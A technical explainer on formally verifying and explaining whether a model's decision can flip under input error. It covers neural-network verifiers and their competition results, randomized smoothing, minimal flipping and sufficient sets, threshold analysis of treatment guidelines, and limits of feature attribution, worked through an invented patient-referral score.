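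Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers work with logical statements such as "either x is positive and a = x, or x is not positive and a = 0". They try combinations of these cases and record which ones led to a contradiction so they don't repeat them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter wrote in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that nobody had shown exact methods of either kind to work on networks with more than about 100,000 neuron outputs.

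The counterpart of interval arithmetic for tree ensembles finds the worst leaf each tree can reach within the bounds and adds up the results. It fails for the same reason. Suppose lactate is between 2.1 and 2.5 and three trees vote. The first votes to refer if lactate is at least 2.2, the second votes to refer if it is below 2.4, and the third votes to refer throughout the range. The first two trees can each vote against referral, so a tree-by-tree check cannot rule out a majority against it. But they cannot both vote against it at once, because no lactate value is both below 2.2 and at least 2.4. Splitting the range at 2.2 leaves at most one opposing vote in each part, which proves the referral stable.

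The integer program that Kantchelian and colleagues wrote for finding the nearest flip avoids this problem, because it requires every tree to end in a leaf that the same input can reach. To prove stability, the solver does not even have to finish. While it runs, it maintains a lower limit on the distance to the nearest flip. If distance is the largest change in units of the error bounds, the tester can stop as soon as that limit exceeds 1. (Another exact approach compiles a random forest into a logical circuit.)

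### How well verifiers work in practice

The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers that began in 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2026 results. The organisers ran thirteen tools on cloud computers of equal cost. Each task consisted of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. Many of the properties concerned whether a classification was stable, but others concerned, for example, whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within safe limits.

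A tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and none for an undecided one, and it lost 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each set of tasks scored 100. The regular track had 3,373 tasks across 24 sets.

| Tool | Score | Violation found | Property proved | Undecided | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1st) | 2,344 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 208 | 1 |
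| Vibecheck (2nd) | 2,279 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 265 | 0 |
| PyRAT (3rd) | 1,814 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 694 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT (4th) | 1,726 | 998 | 1,639 | 642 | 94 |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 665 | 1,007 | 544 | 1,808 | 14 |

The winner solved 94% of the tasks and left 6% undecided, a category that includes any tasks that a tool did not attempt. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs one gradient search and then bound propagation without any splitting. It found 85% as many violations as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so the elaborate methods matter mostly for proofs. The gap in proofs is probably smaller on everyday problems, because the designers of several sets removed tasks that simple bound propagation could already prove.

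Small networks with few inputs are the most relevant to decisions like the invented referral, and they are now fairly easy to verify. One set of test problems, ACAS Xu, uses 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN usually needed about two seconds or less.

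The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with perturbations ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. The time limits averaged 20 minutes per task. But on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it left 77 of 200 tasks undecided, more than a third of all the tasks it failed to decide. In those tasks, every pixel could change by 1/255 and the time limit was 100 seconds. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed. The type of network and the size of the perturbation set matter at least as much.

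Training also affects how easy it is to prove a network stable. One set used six image classifiers trained specifically to make proofs easier. When the set's designer gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 stability questions about them, it still timed out on 5%. The competition used 60 of these questions, chosen to include many hard ones, and the winner solved 38.

No verifier can be fast on every network unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is wrong. One designer built a set of small networks from logic puzzles so that each network has a violation exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was always fast would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly.

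### Whether to trust the verdict

A flip is easy to check, but a verdict of "proved stable" depends on the verifier having no bugs. The competition organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof goes unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. But the designers of that set had removed the tasks for which they could find a counterexample, so the remaining tasks were unlikely to expose a false proof. ACT also received ten penalties on other sets. Its result may be a real advance, but it needs confirmation.

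Penalties don't always mean false proofs. Agate, which finished last with 955 penalties, had a bug that corrupted the counterexamples it returned. SobolBox, however, sometimes reports that a property holds after only sampling and searching, and its developer describes those verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. A tester should therefore find out what "proved" means for a particular tool before repeating the word.

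Researchers can test a verifier on the set of logic puzzles, which has known answers, and on SoundnessBench, which contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. The winner's only penalty came from SoundnessBench. Vibecheck, which Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, received no penalties. As a long-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output their proofs in a form that a separate program can check.

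Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed model uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and so can round the score. If the invented patient's lactate is 1.975 and the other inputs are as recorded, the exact score is 0.5 and the rule refers the patient. A computer might get 0.49999999999999994 and not refer them, while another that adds the terms in a different order might get 0.5 and refer them.

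Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another returned a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rule, the input must be within the stated bounds, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it with fixed software. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer does not count as evidence against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because their reference software also rounds, and a borderline case could give a different result on another system.

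A tester can avoid most rounding problems by proving slightly more than necessary, for example that the score is always at least 0.501 instead of 0.5. The extra 0.001 is far larger than typical rounding error in a small model. If only the stricter property fails, the decision is so close to the threshold that its stability depends on how the computer rounds, and the tester should report that.

### Randomized smoothing

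Unlike verifiers, which need access to the inside of the model, randomized smoothing needs only the model's outputs, and it works for models of any size. However, its guarantee applies to a smoothed model g built from the original model f, not to f itself. To make a decision, g runs f on many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common result.

Cohen and colleagues proved that g's decision cannot change within a certain distance of the input. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most frequent decision and p_B that of the second most frequent, the certified radius is:

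R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With two possible decisions, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The proof uses the model that would be easiest to flip among all those that give the top decision on a share p_A of the noisy inputs. That model has a straight boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the input by a distance d lowers its share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

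For the invented patient, suppose the noise on each input has a standard deviation equal to that input's error bound, with age fixed. The rule then refers the patient in 86.7% of draws, so R = Φ⁻¹(0.867) = 1.11 in units of the bounds. This equals the Euclidean distance to the nearest flip found earlier. Cohen and colleagues show that R always equals that distance for linear models, for which f and g make the same decisions.

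With other models, the original model f and the smoothed model g can differ. Suppose f refers the patient at every lactate except those between 2.19 and 2.20. The recorded lactate is 2.3 and σ is 0.2. Of the noisy values, 1.7% fall in that gap, so p_A is 98.3% and R is 0.42. The certificate correctly states that g refers the patient at every lactate from 1.88 to 2.72, but f flips at 2.195, which is inside that range. A hospital that certifies g but continues to use f therefore has no guarantee.

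Using g instead requires many runs of the model for each decision, and the noise removes information. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of images, and both right and provably stable within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 1, it was right on 44%, and both right and provably stable within a radius of 3 on 12%.

The exact value of p_A is also unknown, so the tester estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence limit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) reports that Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 samples with a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, and gave no certificate when the lower limit was one half or less. For the invented patient, that many samples would reduce the radius only slightly, to about 1.10. Even if all 100,000 samples agree, the radius cannot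 exceed 3.8σ.

This limit matters because standard smoothing uses the same noise in every direction and so certifies a ball, while separate error bounds form a box. Dividing each input by its error bound, as in the example, makes the bounds equal, but the corners of the box can still lie outside the ball. With three uncertain inputs, the corners are 1.73 bounds away from the recorded values, so a radius of 1.11 does not reach them. With 50 inputs, they are 7.1 bounds away, and covering them would require noise almost twice as large as the bounds. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later variants of smoothing that certify other shapes.

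### What a proof leaves open

Like any worst-case result, a proof that no flip exists covers only errors within the assumed bounds. A tester who doubts those bounds can repeat the proof with wider ones and report the widest for which it succeeds.

A proof also covers only the function that the verifier received, which is often not the whole system. Suppose the software converts lactate into a category, "raised" from 2.2 upwards and "normal" below, before passing it to a network. An error of 0.2 in a reading of 2.3 can then change the category. A proof that allows small errors in the other inputs but holds the category fixed misses this change. The tester should apply the error bounds to the raw values and include the preprocessing in the function under test. Two of the competition's sets similarly include additional calculations in the network to be verified. One adds layers that calculate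 whether a power-grid plan breaks any limit. The other adds a second network that generates distorted images, so that the verifier can vary the amount of distortion.

Developers sometimes simplify a system so that it can be verified. The competition's set on database software originally used several small networks and a switch that chose between them. Many verifiers cannot handle such a switch, so the designers trained one larger network to replace them all. The object detector in another set is a version of the YOLOv2 model with a much smaller network at its core. These simplifications are reasonable for a competition, but in a hospital or a bank, a proof about a simplified replacement would not apply to the model that makes the decisions.

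### Language models

Nobody can yet verify a full-size language model in this way. In the competition set safeNLP, verifiers check only a small part of a text system. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the part being checked, a network with 128 hidden neurons, classifies that list, for example to detect users asking whether they are talking to a machine. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box around the resulting lists. The two best verifiers settled all 1,080 tasks, each with a limit of 20 seconds, and 662 of the boxes contained a flip. But many points in such a box may not correspond to any sentence, and a proof covers other rewordings only if their numbers also fall inside the box.

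Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked the output of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, under tiny changes to the numbers that represent each word. These changes, of size 0.001 to 0.002, span only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so a certificate doesn't cover even one changed word. The method treats the network as roughly linear near the input and adds an allowance for the error this causes. In practice, they estimate the allowance from samples and multiply it by a safety factor of up to 2. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but a sampled estimate can be too low, so these results are not full proofs. They also give a formula for the allowance that needs no samples, but its bounds are much looser.

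Much of the difficulty comes from the number of layers in a model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) explain that the set of possible values a verifier tracks tends to become too loose to be useful as it passes through many layers. They propose verifying each block of layers separately, then showing that every possible output of one block is within the set already verified for the next. For now, the sets they can verify are too small for this, by a factor of about five at one layer of GPT-2. A better verifier would not make the models stable either. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a synonym, the model's prediction of the next word changed in 21% of cases.

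Smoothing avoids the problem of depth because it needs only the model's answers. For text, the noise is random changes to words, such as masking them or substituting synonyms. *CluCERT* (2025) filters the altered text, then calculates the certified radius on the filtered version. Smoothing counts votes for a fixed set of answers, but a language model writes free text, and two differently worded replies may express the same decision. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a classifier that judges whether replies are equivalent. The guarantee holds only if the classifier's error rate stays below a known limit, and the tester would have to establish that separately.

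*BEAVER* (2025) calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that a language model's response to a single fixed prompt meets a given requirement. It builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. If the finished responses that meet the requirement have a total probability of 70%, and the unfinished ones 10%, the true probability is between 70% and 80%. This replaces repeated sampling as a way to measure how much a model's answer varies from run to run, but the calculation has to start again if one word of the prompt changes.

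## Identifying the features that cause the flip

A search or a verifier that finds a flip returns a complete altered input, which often contains more changes than necessary. For the invented patient, the worst corner of the box has a lactate of 2.1, a heart rate of 94 and a pressure of 113, and its score is 0.37. Putting the heart rate back to 98 raises the score only to 0.45, so the rule still doesn't refer the patient. The heart rate change was unnecessary, so a clinician deciding which measurement to repeat needs an answer that leaves it out.

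### One input at a time

The simplest approach is to vary one input while holding the others at their recorded values, and see how far it can move without flipping the decision. The range of values that leaves the decision unchanged is the input's invariant interval. For a linear score, the distance from the recorded value to the end of the interval is the margin divided by the absolute value of the input's weight. For lactate, this is 0.26/0.8 = 0.325.

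| Input | Recorded value | Change needed for a flip | Invariant interval | Values within the error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 | Fall of 8.7 | About 61.3 and above | 70 |
| Lactate | 2.3 | Fall of 0.325 | 1.975 and above | 2.1 to 2.5 |
| Heart rate | 98 | Fall of 13 | 85 and above | 94 to 102 |
| Systolic pressure | 108 | Rise of 8.7 | Up to about 116.7 | 103 to 113 |

Every value within each input's error bound lies inside that input's invariant interval, so no single error within these bounds can flip the decision. Each interval has no limit on one side because moving the input in that direction only strengthens the case for referral, as a higher lactate does. In a nonlinear model, the decision can change at the end of the interval and change back further out.

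An invariant interval is valid only if the other inputs are correct. If the true pressure is 113, the margin shrinks to 0.11 and the interval for lactate starts at about 2.16, which is inside the analyser's error range.

### Threshold analysis of treatment guidelines

Medical statisticians calculate the same kind of interval to test treatment guidelines, using a method called threshold analysis. Guideline panels often rely on a network meta-analysis, which combines trials of several treatments. It can compare two treatments that no trial has compared directly, as long as trials have compared each with a third. The panel then recommends the treatment with the best estimated effect. The inputs to this decision are trial results, which can be biased if a trial is badly run.

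Phillippo, Dias and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis*, calculate how far each result would have to shift before the recommendation changed, and which treatment would then be recommended. In their model, a shift in one trial's result moves every estimated effect in proportion. To find the shift at which an alternative overtakes the recommended treatment, they divide the recommended treatment's current lead over it by the amount that lead shrinks per unit of shift. This is the same division of margin by weight as before, with a separate margin for each alternative. The smallest such shift in a given direction is the limit, on that side, of the interval within which the recommendation stays the same.

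They applied this to 14 trials of six clot-dissolving treatments, where treatment 3 had the lowest estimated mortality. Only one trial had compared treatment 6 directly with treatment 3. A shift of 0.01 in that trial's log odds ratio, or about 1% in the odds of death, would make treatment 6 the best. Shifts of 0.06 and 0.14 in two other trials would make treatment 5 the best. All three shifts lie within the trials' 95% confidence intervals, so the recommendation could be due to chance alone. For at least seven other trials, no plausible shift would change the recommendation. Phillippo and colleagues conclude that a panel would probably recommend any of treatments 3, 5 and 6, unless one was better on cost or side effects.

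One trial compared three treatments and so supplied two results, and a single flaw in the trial could bias both. If only the second result were biased, it would have to shift by 5.28, an almost 200-fold change in the odds, for treatment 5 to become the best. But if the first result also shifted by 0.14, a shift of 0.02 in the second would be enough. Checking the results separately would have made the switch to treatment 5 look impossible.

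Threshold analysis also shows where checking the evidence is worth the effort. Caldwell, Ades and colleagues (2016), in *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis*, compared thresholds with ratings from GRADE, a system panels commonly use to rate the quality of evidence. One example was a recommendation of low-fat diets, which led to an estimated 7.9 kg more weight loss over a year than no diet. Of the ten comparisons between types of diet, six could be biased by 5 kg in either direction without changing the recommendation. In three others, a bias of about 1 kg would make low-carbohydrate diets the best. The last would need a bias of 4.5 kg, which is hardly plausible, yet its evidence had a low GRADE rating. Across this example and another on osteoporosis drugs, Caldwell and colleagues found no relation between a comparison's rating and whether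 it could change the recommendation. Poor evidence may have little influence on a decision, and so may an inaccurate input to a score.

Whether a recommendation is robust can also depend on the outcome measured. Wells, Bujkiewicz and Hubbard (2022), in *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations*, studied programmes to prevent accidents among young children at home. The most intensive programme was best both for getting families to fit stair gates and for getting them to store household products safely, but only the stair-gate result was robust.

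### Flipping sets and sufficient sets

Because errors can combine, the tester also has to consider sets of inputs. Two kinds of set are useful, and both depend on the error bounds:

- A set of features A is a *flipping set* if some x′ in S(x) differs from x only in features in A and has f(x′) ≠ f(x). It is minimal if no smaller part of it is also a flipping set.
- A set of features B is a *sufficient set* if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x) that has the recorded values for all the features in B.

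Age has an error bound of zero in the invented case, which leaves these combinations of two or more inputs:

| Inputs that move | Inputs held | Largest fall in the score | Flip (margin 0.26)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, heart rate | Pressure | 0.24 | No |
| Heart rate, pressure | Lactate | 0.23 | No |
| Lactate, pressure | Heart rate | 0.31 | Yes |
| All three | None | 0.39 | Yes |

Lactate and pressure form the only minimal flipping set. Changing all three inputs together also flips the decision, but that set contains the pair. Keeping either lactate or pressure fixed guarantees the referral, but keeping only heart rate fixed does not.

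Every flipping set shares at least one feature with every sufficient set. If a flipping set A and a sufficient set B had no feature in common, changing only features in A would flip the decision while every feature in B kept its recorded value, which contradicts the definition of a sufficient set. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every minimal flipping set is sufficient, because a flip that left the set unchanged would need a flipping set that shares no feature with it. A complete list of one kind of minimal set is therefore enough to work out the other.

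In practice, a clinician can't settle the matter by repeating the heart-rate measurement alone, but a better lactate or pressure reading might settle it. However, holding an input at its recorded value is a strict condition. With lactate held, errors in the other two inputs can still lower the score by 0.23, leaving only 0.03 of the margin. A second lactate test that again gave 2.3 would therefore have to be accurate to within 0.0375 to guarantee the referral. It may be more realistic to measure both lactate and pressure with half the original error. If the readings stay the same, the largest fall is then 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.075 = 0.235, which is less than the margin.

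The sufficient sets also change with the error bounds. For the patient with the handheld lactate meter, whose error could be as large as 1.0, an error in lactate can lower the score by 0.8, enough to flip the decision on its own. Holding pressure fixed therefore no longer guarantees the decision, and every sufficient set has to include lactate.

### Freeing features one by one

For a model that isn't linear, the tester can find a sufficient set by asking a verifier a series of questions:

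1. Start with every feature held at its recorded value.
2. Choose a feature and let it move within its bound, along with all the features already freed.
3. If the verifier proves that no flip exists, leave the feature free. If it finds a flip, hold the feature again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

The features still held at the end form a sufficient set. The set is also minimal, because each held feature caused a flip when it moved together with the features freed before it, and that flip is still possible after the procedure frees more features.

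For the invented patient, suppose the procedure tests the features in the order age, heart rate, lactate, blood pressure. Verification shows that the first three can vary together without flipping the decision, because they lower the score by at most 0.24. The decision can flip if blood pressure varies too, so the procedure returns blood pressure as the sufficient set. If blood pressure came before lactate in the order, the procedure would return lactate instead.

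The order in which inputs are freed can also affect how many must be held. If the bound on heart rate were ±5.2 instead of ±4, errors in lactate and either of the other two inputs could together flip the decision (0.16 + 0.104 = 0.264). Freeing lactate first would then force the procedure to hold both heart rate and pressure, although holding lactate alone would have been enough. No input in a minimal set can be freed, but a smaller set may still exist.

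The same idea works in reverse to reduce a known flip to a minimal flipping set. The tester starts with all the features free and holds them one at a time, releasing a feature again only if holding it removes every flip. Showing that no flip remains also requires a proof. A tester who has only a search method can still find a smaller flipping set, but it may contain unnecessary features because the search missed a flip that uses fewer.

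#### Neural networks and undecided features

Verifiers often run out of time on large networks. The usual response is to hold the undecided feature fixed. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain many features that could have moved safely. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, put such features in a separate group and let them move in all later tests, which then cover a larger region and make flips easier to find.

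Their small example is a network trained on breast-cancer data with nine features. The usual procedure freed features 1 to 5 and 8, found a flip for feature 6, and ran out of time on features 7 and 9. When the undecided feature 7 was left free to move in later tests, the verifier found flips for features 8 and 9. The list of held features grew from three to four, but three of the four now come with an input that flips the decision. The flip for feature 8 depends on feature 7 moving too, because the usual procedure had proved that feature 8 could move safely with the first five.

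FaVeX, a program by De Palma and colleagues, also saves time by reusing work. Each proof starts from the splits that the previous one needed, and the search for a flip can start from the previous near miss. FaVeX also tries to free many features at once and halves the group when that fails. On a network with 20 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits, testing pixels in groups instead of one by one cut the time per image from 183 seconds to 65. FaVeX was up to 13 times faster than earlier procedures on networks of this size and up to 16 times faster on networks with 100 hidden neurons.

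The difference in approach matters most on large networks. For one with about 230,000 neurons, where each pixel could change by a quarter of its full range, the results averaged over three digit images were:

| Procedure | Time per image | Pixels held (of 784) | Pixels with a flip found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold undecided pixels | 4 hours | 452 | 0 |
| Let undecided pixels move | 74 minutes | 457 | 207 |

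On small colour photographs, the times were about 7 hours and 1.8 hours. After four hours, the usual procedure had not shown that any of the 452 pixels mattered. Scores and small networks with a few dozen inputs require far fewer questions to the verifier. If the verifier takes two seconds per question, as it did on the collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition, checking a network with 20 inputs takes 40 seconds.

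#### Guarding against one particular flip

When a system has more than two possible decisions, some flips are worse than others. For a traffic-sign reader, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit is much more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign, but a smaller change in the input may be enough to cause the less dangerous mistake. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents ViTaX, a method that lets the user name the decision to guard against. ViTaX ranks features by how strongly they affect the choice between the current decision and the named one. It then uses binary search to find the longest run of top-ranked features that can all change together without the network switching to the named decision.

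ViTaX reports features that can move safely, so the remaining features form a sufficient set against that particular confusion. If a tester ranked the invented patient's inputs by their largest effect on the score, the same procedure would report lactate alone, because adding pressure allows a flip. A reader might conclude from this that lactate is harmless. An error in lactate can't change the decision while every other input is exact, but lactate and pressure together form the only minimal flipping set.

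### Listing every shortest flip in a random forest

Freeing features one by one finds only one sufficient set. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) translates a whole random forest into logical formulas, which can be used to list all the sufficient sets.

The three-tree example from the section on searching illustrates such a formula. One tree tests whether lactate is at least 2.2, another whether it is at least 2.0, and the third whether pressure is below 111. A majority therefore votes to refer exactly when lactate is at least 2.2, or when lactate is at least 2.0 and pressure is below 111. A decision to refer flips if lactate drops below 2.0, or if it drops below 2.2 while pressure is 111 or more.

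A forest of a hundred trees has too many possible majorities to write out. Ji and Darwiche instead use a sorting network, a fixed series of pairwise comparisons that puts any list in order. If it sorts the votes with every yes before every no, the vote in the middle position shows whether at least half the trees voted yes. Each comparison of two votes computes whether at least one is a yes and whether both are. These are the logical operations "or" and "and", so feeding in each tree's formula instead of its vote produces a formula for the whole forest. A second, much slower step converts this formula into a form that allows quick answers about individual decisions.

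Ji and Darwiche's worked example is a single tree that classifies a patient, Susan, as susceptible to a disease. She is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight. Her age and blood type are enough to guarantee the decision, and so are her age and weight. Changing her age alone can flip the decision, and so can changing her blood type and weight together. Each of these flipping sets must share a feature with each sufficient set, because otherwise the unchanged features would still guarantee the decision. Changing her to normal weight and type O flips the decision, but changing her to underweight and type AB does not. Three of the six possible combinations of new blood type and weight flip it, and their method identifies those three.

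The tests covered 19 data sets, with forests of 9 to 100 shallow trees. Preparing the formula for one class took between half a second and 53 minutes, depending on the data set, but this only has to happen once per model. Listing all the shortest flips then took under four seconds per decision on average for every data set. Listing every minimal sufficient set can be much slower. On radar data with 34 features, there were 761 such sets per decision on average, and finding them took 77 seconds. Few users would read a list that long, so the shortest flips are more useful.

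On every data set, the average shortest flip changed fewer than two features. "Shortest" refers to the number of features changed and ignores how far each one moves, so input error may be too small to cause the shortest flip. In the three-tree example, the shortest flip changes only lactate, but moving it below 2.0 takes a change of one and a half times the error bound. Susan's shortest flip likewise requires her age to be wrong, and her date of birth may be certain. A tester who wants flips due to input error should therefore remove all values outside the error bounds before listing any flips. For the three trees, the only flip left changes lactate and pressure together.

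### Why feature attribution misleads

Many AI systems already provide a ranking of the features behind each decision, which one might use to look for the fragile ones. The ranking usually comes from a feature attribution method such as SHAP. SHAP starts from a reference, which can be one typical case or a whole data set. It replaces the reference values with those of the recorded input, one feature at a time, and measures how much each replacement changes the output. A feature's attribution is the average change from its replacement over all the orders in which the replacements could happen.

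For a linear score, the order makes no difference. With a reference patient aged 60 with a lactate of 2.0, a heart rate of 90 and a pressure of 110, the attributions are the contributions calculated at the start:

| Input | Attribution | Largest fall from error | In the minimal flipping set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.30 | 0 | No |
| Lactate | 0.24 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Heart rate | 0.16 | 0.08 | No |
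| Systolic pressure | 0.06 | 0.15 | Yes |

Age has the largest attribution but cannot flip the decision, because its value is exact. Pressure has the smallest attribution but belongs to the pair of inputs that can flip it. This happens because an attribution here is the weight times the distance from the reference patient, while the risk of a flip depends on the weight times the possible error. Pressure's attribution is small because this patient's pressure is close to the reference value. If the reference pressure were 120, the attribution would rise to 0.36 and pressure would rank first, even with the same patient and rule.

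In a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by its distance from the reference gives the feature's weight. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that in other models, the attribution may contain no usable information about nearby inputs.

#### The same attributions for different behaviour

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the reference data. *Linearity* means that if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the recorded input.

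The invented score is a sum of this kind, so it can illustrate the argument. Suppose the lactate term were one of the following, each equal to 0 at the reference value of 2.0:

| Lactate term | Attribution at 2.3 | Effect of an error of up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.8 per unit throughout | 0.24 | Score falls by up to 0.16 if the true lactate is lower |
| Rises by 0.24 between 2.0 and 2.1, then stays flat | 0.24 | None |
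| Rises by 0.40 between 2.0 and 2.1, then falls by 0.8 per unit | 0.24 | Score falls by up to 0.16 if the true lactate is higher |

All three versions give this patient a score of 0.76 and identical attributions for all four inputs. The decision is worst-case stable only with the flat term, where errors can lower the score by at most 0.23. You therefore can't tell from the attributions alone whether an input error could flip the decision, or in which direction that error would be.

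Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens in general under two assumptions. First, the reference data must include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of interest, as 2.0 lies outside the range from 2.1 to 2.5. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour under consideration with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Changing the model far from the patient can then give the attribution any chosen value, while the model behaves the same near the patient.

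In the theorem's test, a user sees the attributions and must say which of two behaviours the model has near the recorded value, such as being sensitive or insensitive to lactate. The user's success rates on the least favourable model of each kind can never add up to more than 1, the total a coin toss achieves.

A result about the least favourable models does not show whether attribution works on the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They then tested how well attributions predicted whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods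 based only on the model's behaviour near the recorded input, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on tables, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

Attribution recovers a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the gradient is reliable for very small changes. For larger changes, the user can run the model on altered inputs. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, the model has ten features and its output can't change faster than its inputs. With about 20,000 runs, a user can detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so a directed search or a verifier is usually better. All of these methods examine the region within the error bounds, which contains the input changes that matter for the decision.

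#### Explanations that jump

A different approach is to design an attribution specifically to point towards a flip. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, show that this runs into another problem. They require the attribution to point in a direction that achieves the outcome the user wants, whenever a change to the input of limited size can achieve it. They also require it to be continuous, so that a tiny change in the input does not produce a completely different explanation.

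A made-up rule refers patients whose blood potassium is 3.5 or lower, or 5.0 or higher, and an explanation may use changes of up to 1.0. Only a downward change leads to referral for a patient at 3.8, and only an upward change does for a patient at 4.7. Between 4.0 and 4.5, either direction works. An explanation that varies continuously with potassium must go from negative to positive somewhere in that range, so it must be zero at some point. At that point it gives no direction, even though a change in either direction could lead to referral.

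Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for every reasonable definition of the user's goal, some continuous model causes this conflict. They require only mild conditions. The goal must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and must be neither impossible nor already met in every case. The possible inputs must also include a line longer than the largest allowed change. The result covers every attribution method and also nearest counterfactuals, which always point towards a flip and therefore have to change abruptly between some nearby inputs. At a potassium of 4.24 the nearest flip is downward and at 4.26 it is upward, so a measurement error far too small to affect the decision reverses the explanation.

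There are several ways to avoid the problem the theorem describes. If the inputs that receive the desired decision form a convex region (one with no dents or holes), as they do with a linear score, the nearest counterfactual under Euclidean distance is unique and moves smoothly as the input changes. Otherwise, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving the user all the directions that work instead of one. For the potassium rule, that means reporting both directions. Listing every minimal flipping set follows the same principle.

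Such a list can still change abruptly. If the invented patient's recorded heart rate were 96 instead of 98, the score would be 0.72 and the margin 0.22. Any two of the three uncertain inputs could then flip the decision, and holding one input fixed would no longer guarantee it. Reporting how close the other sets come to flipping the decision therefore helps. With the original values, lactate and heart rate together fall short of a flip by only 0.02, so a clinician should not treat the heart rate as irrelevant.

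### Causes of the output and causes in the world

Lactate and blood pressure cause the flip only in the sense that changing their values in the record changes the model's output. Changing them in the patient would not necessarily change the illness. A drug that raised this patient's blood pressure to 120 would stop the rule from referring them, but whatever was lowering the pressure might be as dangerous as before.

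Real actions also rarely change only one input. Suppose a drug slows the heart by 10 beats a minute and lowers systolic pressure by 10 mmHg. The slower heart rate lowers the score by 0.20, but the lower pressure raises it by 0.30, so the score goes up, the opposite of what one would predict from heart rate alone. Advising someone on what to do therefore requires a causal model of how actions affect the inputs. A test for input errors doesn't need one, because it concerns different values that might have been recorded for the same patient.

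The tester needs to know which errors occur together. The minimal flipping set for the invented patient applies only if pressure can be wrong while heart rate is right. If both come from one monitor, a fault might make both read too low, in proportion to their error bounds. If the true values were 102 for heart rate, 113 for pressure and 2.1 for lactate, the score would be 0.53 and the referral would stand. If the monitor's errors always took this form, no error within the bounds would flip the decision. The tester should then treat the two readings as a single input, "monitor", with one error that moves both. Values that the software calculates from the same readings, such as a mean and a maximum, should also be grouped.

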